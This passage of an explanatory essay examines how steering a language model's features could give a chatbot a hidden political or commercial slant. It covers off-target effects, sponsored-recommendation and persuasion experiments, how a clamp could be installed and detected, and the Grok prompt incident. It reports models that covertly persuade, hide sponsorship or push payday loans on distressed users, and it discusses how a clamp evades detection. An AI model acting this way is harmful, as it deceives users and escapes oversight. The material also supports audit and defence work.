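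| Opposition to abortion | +50 | +21.6 |
| Left-wing ideologies | −47 | about −25 |
| Political neutrality | +18 | +24 |
| Immigrants taking jobs | – | +3.9 |
| Awareness of discrimination | – | −25 |

Anthropic gives most of these changes as plain percentages, without saying whether "50%" means 50 percentage points or half as many again. The figures must be percentage points, because the left-wing feature lowered anti-immigration answers from 25% to nearly 0%, and a caption in the main article calls this a 25% decrease. As a relative change, it would be almost 100%. The graphs in *Appendix to “Evaluating Feature Steering”* (Durmus and colleagues, 2024) also suggest percentage points, since they plot the share of anti-abortion or anti-immigration answers at each steering strength, though the text never uses the term.

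These changes compare strong steering in one direction with strong steering in the other, so they are larger than the slant an operator would get by starting from the ordinary model, at a strength of zero. If the effect were roughly equal on both sides of zero, turning up the anti-abortion feature would add about 25 points, which is still a large change for a model whose exam scores have hardly moved.

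### Spread to other subjects

In the study, the feature for immigrants taking jobs hardly affected answers about immigration. The anti-abortion feature moved them more than five times as much, although it doesn't seem to fire on text about immigration. Anthropic calls such results off-target effects, meaning changes in behavior that one wouldn't expect from the feature's label. These effects make it harder to give a model a controlled slant.

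Anthropic suspects that the concepts behind the features are correlated. In American politics, people who oppose abortion often also want less immigration, so a direction learned from American text may represent some general conservatism as well as the specific issue. This would also explain why the left-wing feature moved both sets of answers, but not why the immigration feature did so little. That feature may respond to the argument about jobs without much affecting the answer.

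Off-target effects also appeared on BBQ, a benchmark that measures nine kinds of social bias. Raising the feature for gender bias awareness from −5 to 5 increased gender bias scores by 10% and age bias scores by 13%. The gender result is also odd, since one might expect awareness of bias to reduce it. Anthropic suggests that the feature made the model focus on gender, and that this focus was scored as bias.

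Two features, "neutrality and impartiality" and "multiple perspectives", behaved more as their labels suggest. Turning up either one lowered bias scores in all nine categories. The neutrality feature slightly reduced accuracy on BBQ, but the multiple perspectives feature did not. At a strength of 5, the multiple perspectives feature lowered the overall bias score by about 3% and the age bias score by 17%, compared with no steering.

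The political neutrality feature is harder to interpret. It raised the share of anti-abortion answers from 32% to 50%, which Anthropic takes as a sign of neutrality on the issue. But it also raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 24 points, so it moved the model toward the conservative answer on both subjects. A model choosing at random between two answers would also produce an even split. Open-ended answers would show whether the model had become more balanced or was answering regardless of the question.

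### Prompting has similar side effects

A system prompt about one political issue can also slant a model's answers on others. Durmus and colleagues gave the model five instructions about abortion, ranging from strong support for abortion rights to strong opposition, and then asked it about both abortion and immigration.

| Instruction about abortion | Anti-abortion answers | Anti-immigration answers |
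|---|---|---|
| Strongly for abortion rights | 13% | 41% |
| Generally for abortion rights | 13% | 16% |
| Mixed feelings | 47% | 34% |
| Generally against abortion | 83% | 51% |
| Strongly against abortion | 68% | 48% |

Between the two "generally" instructions, anti-abortion answers rose by about 70 points and anti-immigration answers by about 35, so the side effect was about half as large as the intended effect. For the anti-abortion feature, the ratio of side effect to intended effect was 21.6 to 50, or a little over two fifths. The stronger instructions had less predictable effects. Telling the model to oppose abortion in all circumstances produced fewer anti-abortion answers than telling it to oppose abortion generally, and the strongest instruction in favor of abortion rights raised anti-immigration answers to 41%.

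Anthropic calls the comparison preliminary, and it used only five prompts on each subject. Still, the comparison suggests that part of the spread comes from how the model associates political opinions, whether an instruction or a feature introduces them. A model instructed to write as a person who opposes abortion has to fill in that person's other opinions, and the feature may have a similar effect.

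### Why a label can mislead

Researchers often check a feature's label by steering with that feature alone, at one typical strength. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) shows that other strengths and combinations of features can give different results. One feature in Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, activates on sentences such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". It was labelled "AI self-disclaimer", so one would expect turning it up to produce more disclaimers. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen asked the model eight questions about its nature, such as "Are you sentient?", and sampled 12 answers to each at five steering strengths.

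| Steering strength | −1000 | −500 | 0 | 500 | 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3% | 73% | 88% | 34% | 0% |

(The numbers are large because this model's residual stream vectors are typically about 1,600 long.) Turning the feature up made disclaimers rarer, and at 500 the model wrote instead about being "deep in contemplation and introspection". But most of these answers were repetitive, and only 12 of the 96 passed a strict check for repetition and varied vocabulary, compared with 89 of 96 without steering.

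A similar feature in Gemma-2-2B gave a cleaner result. Steering against it, with a vector about a quarter as long as the residual stream vector, cut disclaimers from 97% to 61% of answers. It also raised the share of answers in which the model spoke as "we" from 6% to 100%, an effect the feature's label did not suggest. Nearly 90% of the steered answers passed the same check.

It isn't clear how common such switches are. A search through the 50 features most associated with introspective answers in Qwen found no other coherent switch, partly because steering usually damaged the text before it was strong enough to change the style. The usual automatic checks for loops and very short answers would often have missed this damage. In some settings they found no failures even though the variety of words had fallen to a third of normal.

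Turning down several features together can also cause damage that turning down any one of them does not. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen turned down three features related to introspection in Qwen. Turning down each one alone at the same strength did not harm the model's answers on unrelated tasks, but turning down all three made it put meaningless codes among the ingredients of a tomato soup recipe. This kind of placeholder text appeared in 7 of 72 answers, compared with none of 360 when they turned down other sets of three features, matched for the size of the push. None of these features was political, but someone who clamps several political features together can't assume that their effects will add up.

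Fine-tuning, which any deployed chatbot has been through, may make the problem worse. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* tests steering meant to suppress social stereotypes in models before and after fine-tuning. The steering mainly suppressed stereotypes before fine-tuning but mainly suppressed unrelated outputs afterwards, and aggregate scores did not reveal this.

### Predicting side effects in advance

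Before trying any features, an operator would want to know which will have the smallest side effects. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) tested whether simple statistics can predict this. For 300 features in each of four open models, Duan added the feature's direction at the last token of short Wikipedia passages and took two measurements.

The first is stability, meaning whether the feature has the same effect in different passages. Let $\Delta_i$ be the change in the model's scores for every possible next token in passage $i$, and $\bar{\Delta}$ the average of these changes. Stability is

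$$S = \mathrm{mean}_i \, |\cos(\Delta_i, \bar{\Delta})|$$

The first measure is 1 if the changes all lie along one line, and close to 0 if they have little in common. For the second, spread, Duan counts how many features at a later layer change by more than 0.05 and divides by the size of the effect on the output, so that a feature doesn't look clean merely because it does very little.

Duan then tried to predict these results from statistics that require no steering, such as how close a feature's direction lies to others in the dictionary, how often the feature fires together with others, and how strongly its direction directly affects next-token scores. The table gives rank correlations between predictions and measurements for features held out when fitting the predictor. These correlations use slightly different versions of the two measures that keep the sign of the cosine and leave out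 the division. The last column shows which results were better on new passages for features predicted to be clean than for features predicted to be messy.

| Model | Stability | Spread | Improvement on new passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-small | 0.55 | 0.56 | Both |
| Pythia-70M | 0.59 | 0.61 | Stability only |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.40 | 0.38 | Spread only, by about 4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.45 | 0.63 | Spread only, by about 25% |

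The predictions help rank features but are far from exact, and no single statistic worked best everywhere. In GPT-2, the best predictor of spread was how crowded a feature's surroundings were, and crowded features disturbed more of the later ones. Khan and colleagues had found that crowded features tend to need less strength to steer refusals. If both results hold in the same model, the features that are easiest to steer with may also have the most side effects. In Llama, the best single predictor of spread was a feature's direct effect on next-token scores. Choosing features this way also became less reliable in Llama when Duan used a dictionary four times as large.

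Duan's method counts how many other features move, but it doesn't identify which subjects a model will answer differently on. It might have ranked Anthropic's anti-abortion feature as clean or messy, but it could not have shown that the answers about immigration needed checking. Duan also used one modest strength for nearly all the tests, and effects may be harder to predict at the strengths needed for a visible slant.

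### Steering political stance in newer models

Anthropic's political results all come from multiple-choice questions, which Anthropic lists first among the study's limitations. Studies from 2025 and 2026 have steered political stance in newer open models, but some have the same limitation. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and Aya Expanse families on the Political Compass Test, in which a model must agree or disagree with 62 statements. Steering with the difference between average attention activations for opposing classes of examples shifted answers in English, Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French. But the test doesn't measure what a steered model would write if it could answer freely.

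A forced choice could exaggerate a slant, because a model that would normally present both sides can't do so. *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) makes this argument about the left-leaning results that many models get on such tests. But Gurgurov and colleagues describe earlier work by Röttger and colleagues (2024) in which two older models expressed more ideology in open-ended answers and were more likely to stay neutral or refuse when given multiple-choice questions.

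Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, steered eight open models and changed the political leaning of the statements the models wrote. They argue that a single left-right vector mixes up separate issues. France's National Front, for example, is usually described as far right but supports some left-wing economic policies. In Llama 3 8B, the representation of free markets, which they class as right-wing, overlapped with that of civil liberty, which they class as left-wing. They therefore built separate vectors for economic, diplomatic, civil and social questions. These narrower vectors might reduce how much steering on one issue affects others, though an operator would have to collect examples for each.

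Tam's second study, *The Amplifying Mirror* (2026), gives the most detailed open-ended examples. Tam used about 190,000 tweets by members of Congress to find a direction in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that separates Republican from Democratic text. The study then pushed the residual stream along this direction by 15% to 30% of its length while the model completed 150 sentences on contested issues. At 15%, the model completed "Medicare for All would" with praise for a fairer system when pushed to the left, and described the policy as "a nightmare for taxpayers" when pushed to the right.

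The weakest steering also led the model to invent evidence. In the completion steered to the right, it attributed the view to a real Republican congressman and made up a figure for the tax increase. In other completions, it attributed invented statements to Barack Obama and Anthony Fauci. These false attributions make the slant more persuasive to some readers, but easier to notice for anyone who looks for the source and can't find it.

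The slant also appeared in answers to questions with no explicit political content. When asked for the best places in the United States to move to, the model recommended Austin, Portland, Denver and Seattle when steered left, and Oklahoma City, Omaha, Des Moines, Kansas City and Tulsa when steered right. Its advice about cars and home energy did not split this way. Tam concludes that the partisan direction matters only where a subject has partisan associations in the training data. That seems plausible for these five examples, but an operator who wanted to slant only answers about healthcare would probably not think to check advice on where to live.

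Steering did not reliably produce the intended effects. On repealing Obamacare, steering in either direction produced arguments against repeal. Tam gives examples but does not report how many of the 150 completions moved in the intended direction. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam acknowledges that steering sometimes produced left-leaning text where right-leaning text was expected, and vice versa.

### When a single political feature fails

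*The Neutral Mask* also contains the clearest negative result. This time Tam steered with single SAE features, including one for attacks on the Biden administration and one for progressive advocacy. Using 12 prompts on political, scientific and everyday subjects, Tam compared Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with its base model, which has learned to continue text but has not been trained as an assistant.

The base model continued a sentence about federal diversity programs by calling them "a joke" when the anti-Biden feature was turned up, and a moral imperative when the progressive feature was. In both cases, the Instruct model described what the programs are designed to do, with only a slight change in framing. On abortion, it kept answering that the subject was complex and that opinions differ.

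Tam concludes that Meta's assistant training disconnected the model's political features from the text it writes but left the features in place. The disconnection can't be complete, because *The Amplifying Mirror* slanted the same Instruct model. One likely reason the results differ is that the two interventions moved the model different distances along the partisan direction. At the highest strength in *The Neutral Mask*, the anti-Biden feature moved it only about an eighth as far as the full direction did, and most of the feature's push went in other directions.

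The two studies may also have presented their prompts differently. Many of the slanted completions in *The Amplifying Mirror* read like news articles, some with bylines, as if the model were continuing a document, while the unslanted ones in *The Neutral Mask* read like a chatbot's replies. If the prompts did differ in this way, the stronger results may not carry over to ordinary conversations, where the assistant usually presents both sides, which would reduce the slant. Applying the full partisan direction to the same prompts in the normal chat format and counting the slanted answers would show whether the results hold there.

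### How much slant an operator could get

On present evidence, an operator could probably give a model a moderate political slant without making it noticeably worse at other work. Anthropic shifted the abortion answers of a model then in commercial use by tens of percentage points, at steering strengths where its exam scores held up. Tam changed the stance of open-ended text using steering vectors much shorter than the residual stream vector, although steering one feature at a time was not enough. Researchers have not yet shown this in a current frontier model or over whole conversations with users.

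Keeping the slant to one subject looks much harder. In Anthropic's test, turning up a feature for opposition to abortion also changed the model's answers about immigration, which an operator might never have checked. An operator can test many features and discard the worst, but only for side effects that somebody thinks to measure, and users will ask about other subjects too. People noticed quickly when xAI's chatbot Grok kept returning to one political subject in unrelated conversations in 2025. A milder slant would be less obvious in any one answer, but someone could find it by comparing the model with an unsteered version on subjects the operator never meant to affect.

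## Commercial promotion, and whether users notice a slant

An advertiser's version of Golden Gate Claude would clamp a feature for a brand instead of a bridge. Templeton and colleagues also list a feature in the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary for obviously exaggerated praise, especially of products in advertisements. An advertiser could try clamping that feature too, though they don't report steering the model with it.

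Turning up a brand feature or an exaggerated-praise feature alone would not be enough to promote a product. Text about a brand includes complaints and product recalls, so the brand feature might make the model mention the brand without recommending it. Exaggerated praise isn't tied to any one product, so the praise feature would probably make the model overpraise competitors too. Clamping both at once is risky, since Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that features turned down together can do damage that none of them does alone.

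No published experiment appears to have steered a language model's activations toward a brand or product. The evidence on commercial promotion comes from other methods, mostly written instructions, so it shows how a slant can affect users but not how clamping can affect a model. The closest work on activations concerns recommender systems, which rank items for a user but don't converse. *From Knots to Knobs* (2026) describes inserting an SAE into a recommender that learns only from users' past choices, and using the SAE's features to steer the recommendations. *From Insight to Intervention* (2026) applies a similar method to popularity bias, the tendency to favor already popular items.

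### Why a fixation makes poor advertising

A shoe company wants a chatbot to mention its shoes when someone asks about running, in an answer that is otherwise useful. It gains little if the chatbot brings them up in a cover letter. A clamp applies the same target value in both conversations. Lowering that value would keep the shoes out of the cover letter, but it would also weaken the promotion in the answer about running.

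A weak clamp might still come closer to useful advertising than Golden Gate Claude suggests. When a user asks about running shoes, the model already has a fair chance of naming any of several brands, so a weak clamp could change which one it names without inserting the brand into a cover letter. Tam's partisan steering had a somewhat similar effect, changing advice on where to live but not advice about cars. The promoter would have little control over where the brand appeared, though, and nobody seems to have tried this with a brand.

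Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AdSteer*, build the condition in explicitly. Their method changes the probabilities of the next token and leaves the activations alone, so it is not feature steering, but it shows how much machinery a well-placed mention takes. It works in four steps:

1. Before any conversation, the system files each ad under short phrases that describe what a user might want. For example, it files the writing tool ProWritingAid under "improve analytical writing".
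2. When a user asks something, the system retrieves the ads whose phrases are closest in meaning to the question.
3. While the model writes, the system checks whether the text has begun to spell out a keyword from one of those ads. If two tokens in a row match and the keyword is still incomplete, it starts to favor the tokens that would continue it.
4. It stops when the keyword is complete, when the text goes another way, or when the push has faded.

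If $P(v)$ is the model's own probability for a token $v$ that would continue the keyword, the new probability is

$$P'(v) \propto P(v)\, e^{b}$$

The other tokens keep their original weights, and the system then rescales all the weights to add up to 1. With $b = 2$, a continuation's probability would rise from 10% to about 45%. A small trained network sets a new $b$ at each token, using the model's last-layer activations and the position within the keyword.

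On this description, the push can affect a keyword only from its third token onward, so the method helps the model finish a brand name but doesn't make it start one. The training reward also discourages a fixation, because it counts each keyword once per answer, so repeating one adds no reward, and subtracts a penalty for distorting the model's own probabilities.

Lin and colleagues report that their method scored 14.1% higher overall, on average, than the strongest alternatives on GEM-Bench, a benchmark for advertising in chatbot answers, though these scores don't show how readers respond. The method also used 22.5% fewer tokens than methods that write an answer and then rewrite it around an ad.

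An engineer could attach a similar condition to a clamp, raising a brand feature only while a feature for running shoes is active. The clamp in *Don't Forget It!*, which acts only where its own feature is already active, could increase the emphasis on a brand that the user or the model had already mentioned. In both cases the engineer's rule would determine when the model promotes the product, which matters for whether the model has anything like a goal.

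### Promotion by instruction

An operator can get conditional promotion with a system prompt alone. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated an earlier evaluation by Wu and colleagues on ten open models and two from OpenAI. The system prompt made the model a booking assistant for a travel site that had sponsorship agreements with three airlines. The user wanted to fly to Mumbai, and the model had two flights with comparable schedules, a sponsored one at $1,200 to $1,500 and an unsponsored one at $500 to $700.

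The open models recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9% of trials on average, with individual models ranging from 17% to 81%. The two OpenAI models averaged 53%. In a second test, the user named the cheaper airline and asked to book with it. The open models still brought up the sponsored alternative in 42% of trials, and on average 72% of those answers did not clearly disclose the sponsorship.

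The models were no less likely to promote a product when it could do serious harm. In another test, they were prompted to promote payday lenders to a user who described being in financial distress. Both OpenAI models did so in all 200 trials. The scoring only checked for names and phrases such as "payday loan", so a warning against the lenders would have counted as promotion, but a check of 30 replies suggested that such warnings were rare.

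Users could easily defend themselves by asking for a neutral comparison table first. This cut the open models' rate of sponsored recommendations from 46.9% to 1.0%, and the OpenAI models' rate to zero. A table puts the two prices side by side, and the user's request competes directly with the operator's instruction.

The same request might not work against a clamp, which would stay active while the model filled in the table. In riceissa's game, an instruction not to mention the bridge failed repeatedly. But a table of prices leaves less room for a slant than an open question does, and a mild clamp might be too weak to change a number that the model only has to copy.

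These rates depend on how researchers run the test. Maier and colleagues at first measured a sponsored rate of only 4.7%, because the model judging the answers used up its token limit on reasoning and returned no verdict.

### What shoppers notice

The first experiment on people is small. In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) built a chatbot that inferred a user's interests from the conversation and worked a relevant product into its answers. They assigned 179 people to six groups of about 30. Each group used a version running on either GPT-4o or GPT-3.5, with no ads, unlabeled ads, or ads marked by a "Sponsored" link. The participants believed they were assessing the chatbot's personality.

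Depending on the group, between 67% and 88% of the people who received ads noticed products or brands in the answers, but fewer recognized them as advertising. One participant wrote that the chatbot seemed to be "just giving suggestions". About half of those who had the "Sponsored" link on their screen said they had not noticed it. Almost nobody clicked on it, and more people asked the chatbot about the ads or told it to stop.

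Participants rated answers with unlabeled ads as more credible and helpful than answers without ads, perhaps because a named product reads like concrete advice. Labeling the ads made the chatbot seem less trustworthy and more intrusive, even though many people overlooked the label.

The ads did little damage to the model's other abilities. Its accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, fell from 64.6% to 62.2%. Auto Steer had lowered the smaller Llama model's score on questions from the same exam by 20 points, though the models and behaviors were different. But a language model acting as judge preferred the answers without ads.

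Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, ran a much larger experiment that also measured what people chose. They had 2,012 regular e-book readers, about 400 per condition, pick a book from a real catalog of about 5,500 titles. The software secretly marked a random fifth of the displayed books as sponsored, so someone choosing blindly would pick a sponsored one about 20% of the time. The chatbots ran on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models followed written instructions and were not steered.

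| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books ranked first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books listed first in neutral terms | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Participants named the books they thought the chatbot was promoting. The detection score is the share of those books that were actually sponsored, and it is zero for anyone who noticed no bias. Putting sponsored books first made little difference, but telling the chatbot to persuade had a very large effect. The five models did not differ significantly in how well they persuaded.

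Open persuasion moved choices about 41 points above the 20% expected by chance, and hidden persuasion moved them about 21 points. Only 14.6% of people under hidden persuasion reported any bias, compared with 22.3% under open persuasion. Judging by Salvi and colleagues' other figures, about 12% of people using the search engine and 10% of those using the neutral chatbot also reported bias. An advertiser could therefore hide the intent and keep about half the effect, while making users only slightly more suspicious than a neutral list would.

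Salvi and colleagues had predicted that disclosure would reduce persuasion. The share of people who took a sponsored book fell from 61.2% without labels to 55.5% with them, but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers had planned the sample to detect differences of about ten percentage points, so labels may have a small benefit that the experiment missed. The labels did not restore a free choice, since more than half of the people who received a warning still took a sponsored book.

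After choosing, participants could keep the book or take a dollar. Roughly a third kept the book in every condition, and Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots had created genuine conviction. This seems too strong, because the sponsored books were a random fifth of those on display. On average they were as good as the rest, so people lost little by being steered toward them. Promoting an overpriced product, like the flight to Mumbai, would be a harder test. When participants learned what had happened, the share keeping the book fell by about five points in the three persuasion conditions and by about one point in the search condition.

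The transcripts show that, under open persuasion, the chatbots described almost every sponsored book in superlatives. They also attached caveats to the other books or described them flatly, and these two ways of treating the other books were the strongest predictors of someone choosing a sponsored book. This is a correlation, because the models chose their own tactics in each conversation. The analysis could hardly detect the effect of superlatives, because nearly every sponsored book got them.

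If much of a promotion's effect comes from disparaging the alternatives, a clamp on exaggerated praise would be a poor substitute for an instruction. The model has to describe one book warmly and its rivals coolly in the same answer, so it has to track which is which. A written instruction can specify this, but it's hard to see how holding one feature at one value could.

### Political slants and their readers

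The book experiment doesn't show whether people would overlook a political slant as often. Few shoppers have a firm opinion of a novel they haven't read, but many users already have opinions on abortion or taxes. Those users would probably notice a slant against their views sooner than one that agreed with them.

Researchers have studied political persuasion by language models more than commercial persuasion, and Salvi and colleagues cite studies in which models influenced voters. Maier and colleagues describe an earlier trial in which GPT-4 was more persuasive than human debaters when it had personal information about its opponent. Open debate differs from a hidden slant because the opponent knows that someone is trying to change their mind. To test a slant like the ones Tam produced, researchers would have to measure people's opinions before and after they used the model and ask whether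 they had noticed anything.

### Advertising in chatbots in late 2026

Chatbot advertising is already a large business, but the biggest program keeps ads outside the answers. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on February 9, 2026, for adults on its free tier and its cheaper Go subscription. By October 21, the ads had reached 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) puts ad revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion at the end of August.

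OpenAI promises in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers, and that it always labels ads as sponsored and separates them visually from the answer. It chooses ads based on the topic of the conversation and the user's past chats and responses to ads. Advertisers receive only totals such as views and clicks. In March OpenAI reported that the ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust, but gave no figures.

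As far as outsiders can tell, the technical design fits the promise. Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, reports that a language model interprets the conversation and an auction places the ads. EconoTimes adds that this system runs separately from the one that writes the replies.

OpenAI has changed other parts of the policy quickly. At the launch, it said ads could not appear near health, mental health or politics. *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026) reports that by August the company allowed some health and finance ads and had changed its rules four times since March. In October it was testing more ads, which *OpenAI is testing more ads in ChatGPT* (Bonifacic, 2026) describes as display ads.

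Maier and colleagues note that Google extended advertising to the desktop version of its AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, in May 2025, and to eleven more countries by that December. Kitson (2026), in *ChatGPT shows adverts for a quarter of commercial search queries*, reports that the search consultancy SE Ranking tried 50,000 prompts and found ads on 25% to 30% of commercial questions in ChatGPT, about as often as in Google's AI Mode. According to Search Engine World's *OpenAI Starts Showing Ads in ChatGPT, a New Frontier for Paid Search*, Anthropic made staying ad-free a selling point when OpenAI began testing ads.

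If OpenAI keeps its promise, its ads are closer to the neutral lists in the book experiment, which hardly affected choices, than to the chatbot that tried to persuade users. The comparison is loose, because those lists carried no labels and appeared within the chatbot's recommendations. It would no longer hold if a payment affected the answer itself, and a user reading a recommendation has no direct way to rule that out.

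### Brand preferences that nobody paid for

A model may keep recommending one brand even if no sponsor is involved. In *How Language Models Learn Taste*, Parikh (2026) asked 102 models about 42 kinds of product. The models most often said Nike when asked to name a running shoe brand, but Brooks when asked for a recommendation and then for the one they would pick. The most common answer changed in 26 of the 42 categories, usually from a market leader to a smaller brand with a specialist following, such as from Chrome to Firefox or from Google to DuckDuckGo.

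Parikh traced the change through three open models whose developers released a version from each stage of training. The shift came during preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of answers with one marked as better. In this stage, the models became 11 to 24 percentage points more likely to prefer the specialist brand over the market leader when given a list. Yet in 260,000 such pairs for one model, the answer marked as better named the specialist brand in response to a relevant request only three times. The same stage changed one model's choice of sauce from ketchup to pesto. Parikh suspects that the models learned a general taste from the other language models that judged the answers, but has not established this.

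A commercial slant is therefore hard to recognize from recommendations alone. Most chatbots recommend Brooks, for example, so one that does so doesn't stand out. A preference that only one company's models share looks more suspicious. Parikh found that Anthropic's models named Claude 92% of the time when asked to recommend an AI assistant, while other companies' models named it 15% of the time. But self-interest doesn't explain models' preferences in general, because Google's models recommended Google's search engine and browser less often than other companies' models did.

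## What it takes to put a clamp into a deployed product, and what would reveal it

Users of a closed chatbot such as ChatGPT can send it text and change the settings the company offers, but they can't access the model's activations. Clamping a feature requires changing either the model's weights or the software that runs them.

### Who could do it

Only the developer, an employee with enough access, or an intruder could install a clamp in a closed model. An employee acting alone is a realistic worry. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, has twice blamed staff for unapproved changes to Grok's behavior, although both were changes to the system prompt.

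A business that builds a product on someone else's closed model usually can't clamp the model's features. A travel site can write the system prompt for its booking assistant, and some developers let customers fine-tune a model, but clamping requires access to the activations, which stay on the developer's servers. Most companies with something to sell therefore lack that access unless a developer offers steering as a service, as Goodfire did in its Llama demo.

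Open-weight models are different because anyone can download and alter them. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) points out that the user or the hosting service sets the system prompt of such a model. They also control its activations. People who use an open model through a hosting service may know which model it is supposed to be, but they can't see whether the host has changed it.

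Finding a steering direction is fairly easy in open models. Researchers have published SAEs for several of them, and computing a contrast vector takes only a set of examples. For a closed model, outsiders have neither the activations nor an SAE.

### A stored vector and a running clamp

Adding a fixed vector is simple enough to become part of the model itself. In many networks, the last step of an MLP adds a constant vector called a bias, which is the same for every token in every conversation. If an engineer adds a multiple of a feature's direction to this bias,

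$$\mathbf{b}' = \mathbf{b} + \alpha\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

then in a standard transformer the residual stream after that layer becomes $\mathbf{x} + \alpha\,\mathbf{d}_i$ at every token. This is the "adding" form of steering, and it needs no extra computation. Some architectures, including Llama's, normally have no bias there, so the engineer would have to add one.

A true clamp can't work this way. The amount it adds is $c - f_i(\mathbf{x})$, which differs from token to token, so the encoder has to calculate $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ while the model runs, though a clamp on one feature needs only that feature's part of the encoder. In a model with 8 billion weights and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, reading the feature and adding the correction takes about 8,000 multiplications per token, a millionth of the roughly 8 billion that the model itself needs.

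Anthropic lists training the SAE and editing the residual stream among the significant sources of computing overhead in feature steering. Editing one feature takes negligible arithmetic, so the overhead from editing presumably comes from interrupting software that engineers have optimized to run without stopping.

A run-time clamp is more flexible than a stored bias, which acts on everything the model processes. The host can change the clamp's strength, switch it off for some users, or apply it only to the model's replies. Anthropic's political tests steered both the user's question and the answer, and Anthropic suggests that steering only the answer might be more precise.

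For a feature about one narrow topic, adding a stored vector would usually work as well as clamping, since the two hardly differ there. It would probably be enough for a political slant too. Anthropic's summary of its political tests describes the method as adding a constant along the feature's direction, although for details it refers readers to Templeton and colleagues, who describe a clamp.

### Compared with a prompt and with fine-tuning

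| | Clamp or added vector | System prompt | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Weights or serving software | The operator's settings | Weights, or a developer's fine-tuning service |
| Cost | A dictionary or a set of examples, then tests of strength | Writing a few sentences, plus extra tokens in every conversation | Training data and a training run |
| Precision | Side effects on other subjects; poorer answers at high strength | Similar side effects in one small test, but the text can state conditions | Can learn conditions, but habits may spread beyond them |
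| Traces left | Changed weights, or an extra step in the software | Readable text | Changed weights, training data and training records |

In Anthropic's preliminary comparison, clamping features was not clearly more precise than prompting, since both had side effects of about the same size. A prompt can also state when a behavior should apply, whereas an engineer would have to build those conditions around a clamp. Anthropic did not test conditional steering, in which one feature is changed only when another is active, but lists it as future work.

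If a suspected slant comes from a system prompt, employees can read or leak the prompt and the model can sometimes repeat it, whereas a clamp gives the model no instruction to repeat. To find a clamp, an investigator inside the company would have to compare the weights with an earlier copy and also read the serving code, because a run-time clamp doesn't change the weights.

An auditor with access to the activations should find a strong clamp easily. A feature for one brand or politician should be off on most tokens, so one that is active at every comma and every "the" is plainly abnormal. The auditor needs either a dictionary that contains the feature or a clean copy of the model to compare activations directly.

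### Whether someone with an agenda would choose it

A clamp is usually not the best way to slant a deployed product. An operator who controls the prompt can get a stronger and more selective slant with a few sentences, as the benchmarks and the sponsored-flight tests suggest. Anyone who can edit the weights can normally fine-tune them too, and fine-tuning also beat feature steering in *AxBench*.

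That leaves a rather narrow group of people who can change the serving software or the weights, want to leave no written instruction, and lack the data, computing power or permission for a training run. Someone hosting an open-weight model might fit, as might an engineer on a team that operates a model but doesn't train it. They would also have to accept a cruder result, with side effects on subjects they hadn't thought to test.

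A developer that already has a dictionary of features might also use steering to explore how a slanted model would behave, since it can try thousands of features in an afternoon and adjust the strength of each without retraining. But if the developer then wanted the slant in a product, it could train the model to behave the same way and avoid much of the damage that clamping does to fluency.

No publicly known product has had a hidden clamp. The fixations that have appeared in deployed chatbots came from prompts and from training.

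### Grok and South Africa

On May 14, 2025, Grok began writing about "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated posts on X, the social network that xAI owns. An Associated Press report in Newsday (2025) described such replies to questions about baseball, video games and the renaming of a streaming service. Elon Musk, who controls xAI, had often made similar claims about the treatment of white South Africans. South Africa's government strongly denied that there was any genocide.

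Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, tested Grok with a photo from a dog show and the question "is this true?" Grok answered that the claim of white genocide was highly controversial, then mentioned attacks on farms and an anti-apartheid song. Golbeck noticed that different users were getting nearly identical points, although chatbots normally vary their answers. She concluded that someone had hard-coded the response and had mistakenly made it appear far more often than intended.

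VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces the company's explanation that at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, someone made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt of the Grok bot on X. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and the person who made it bypassed xAI's review process for prompt changes. The company did not publish the wording, identify the person or explain how they bypassed the review.

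Grok had given a similar account to a user who asked why it was obsessed with the subject, replying that it had been "instructed by my creators at xAI" to address it, according to an AFP report on SpaceDaily. Grok could report this instruction because a system prompt is part of the text the model reads, whereas Golden Gate Claude had no such text in its input.

The fault lasted only hours. Users detected it, according to heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt*. By Thursday the replies had disappeared from X, and xAI published its explanation late that day. The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, prevent employees from changing them without review, and have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

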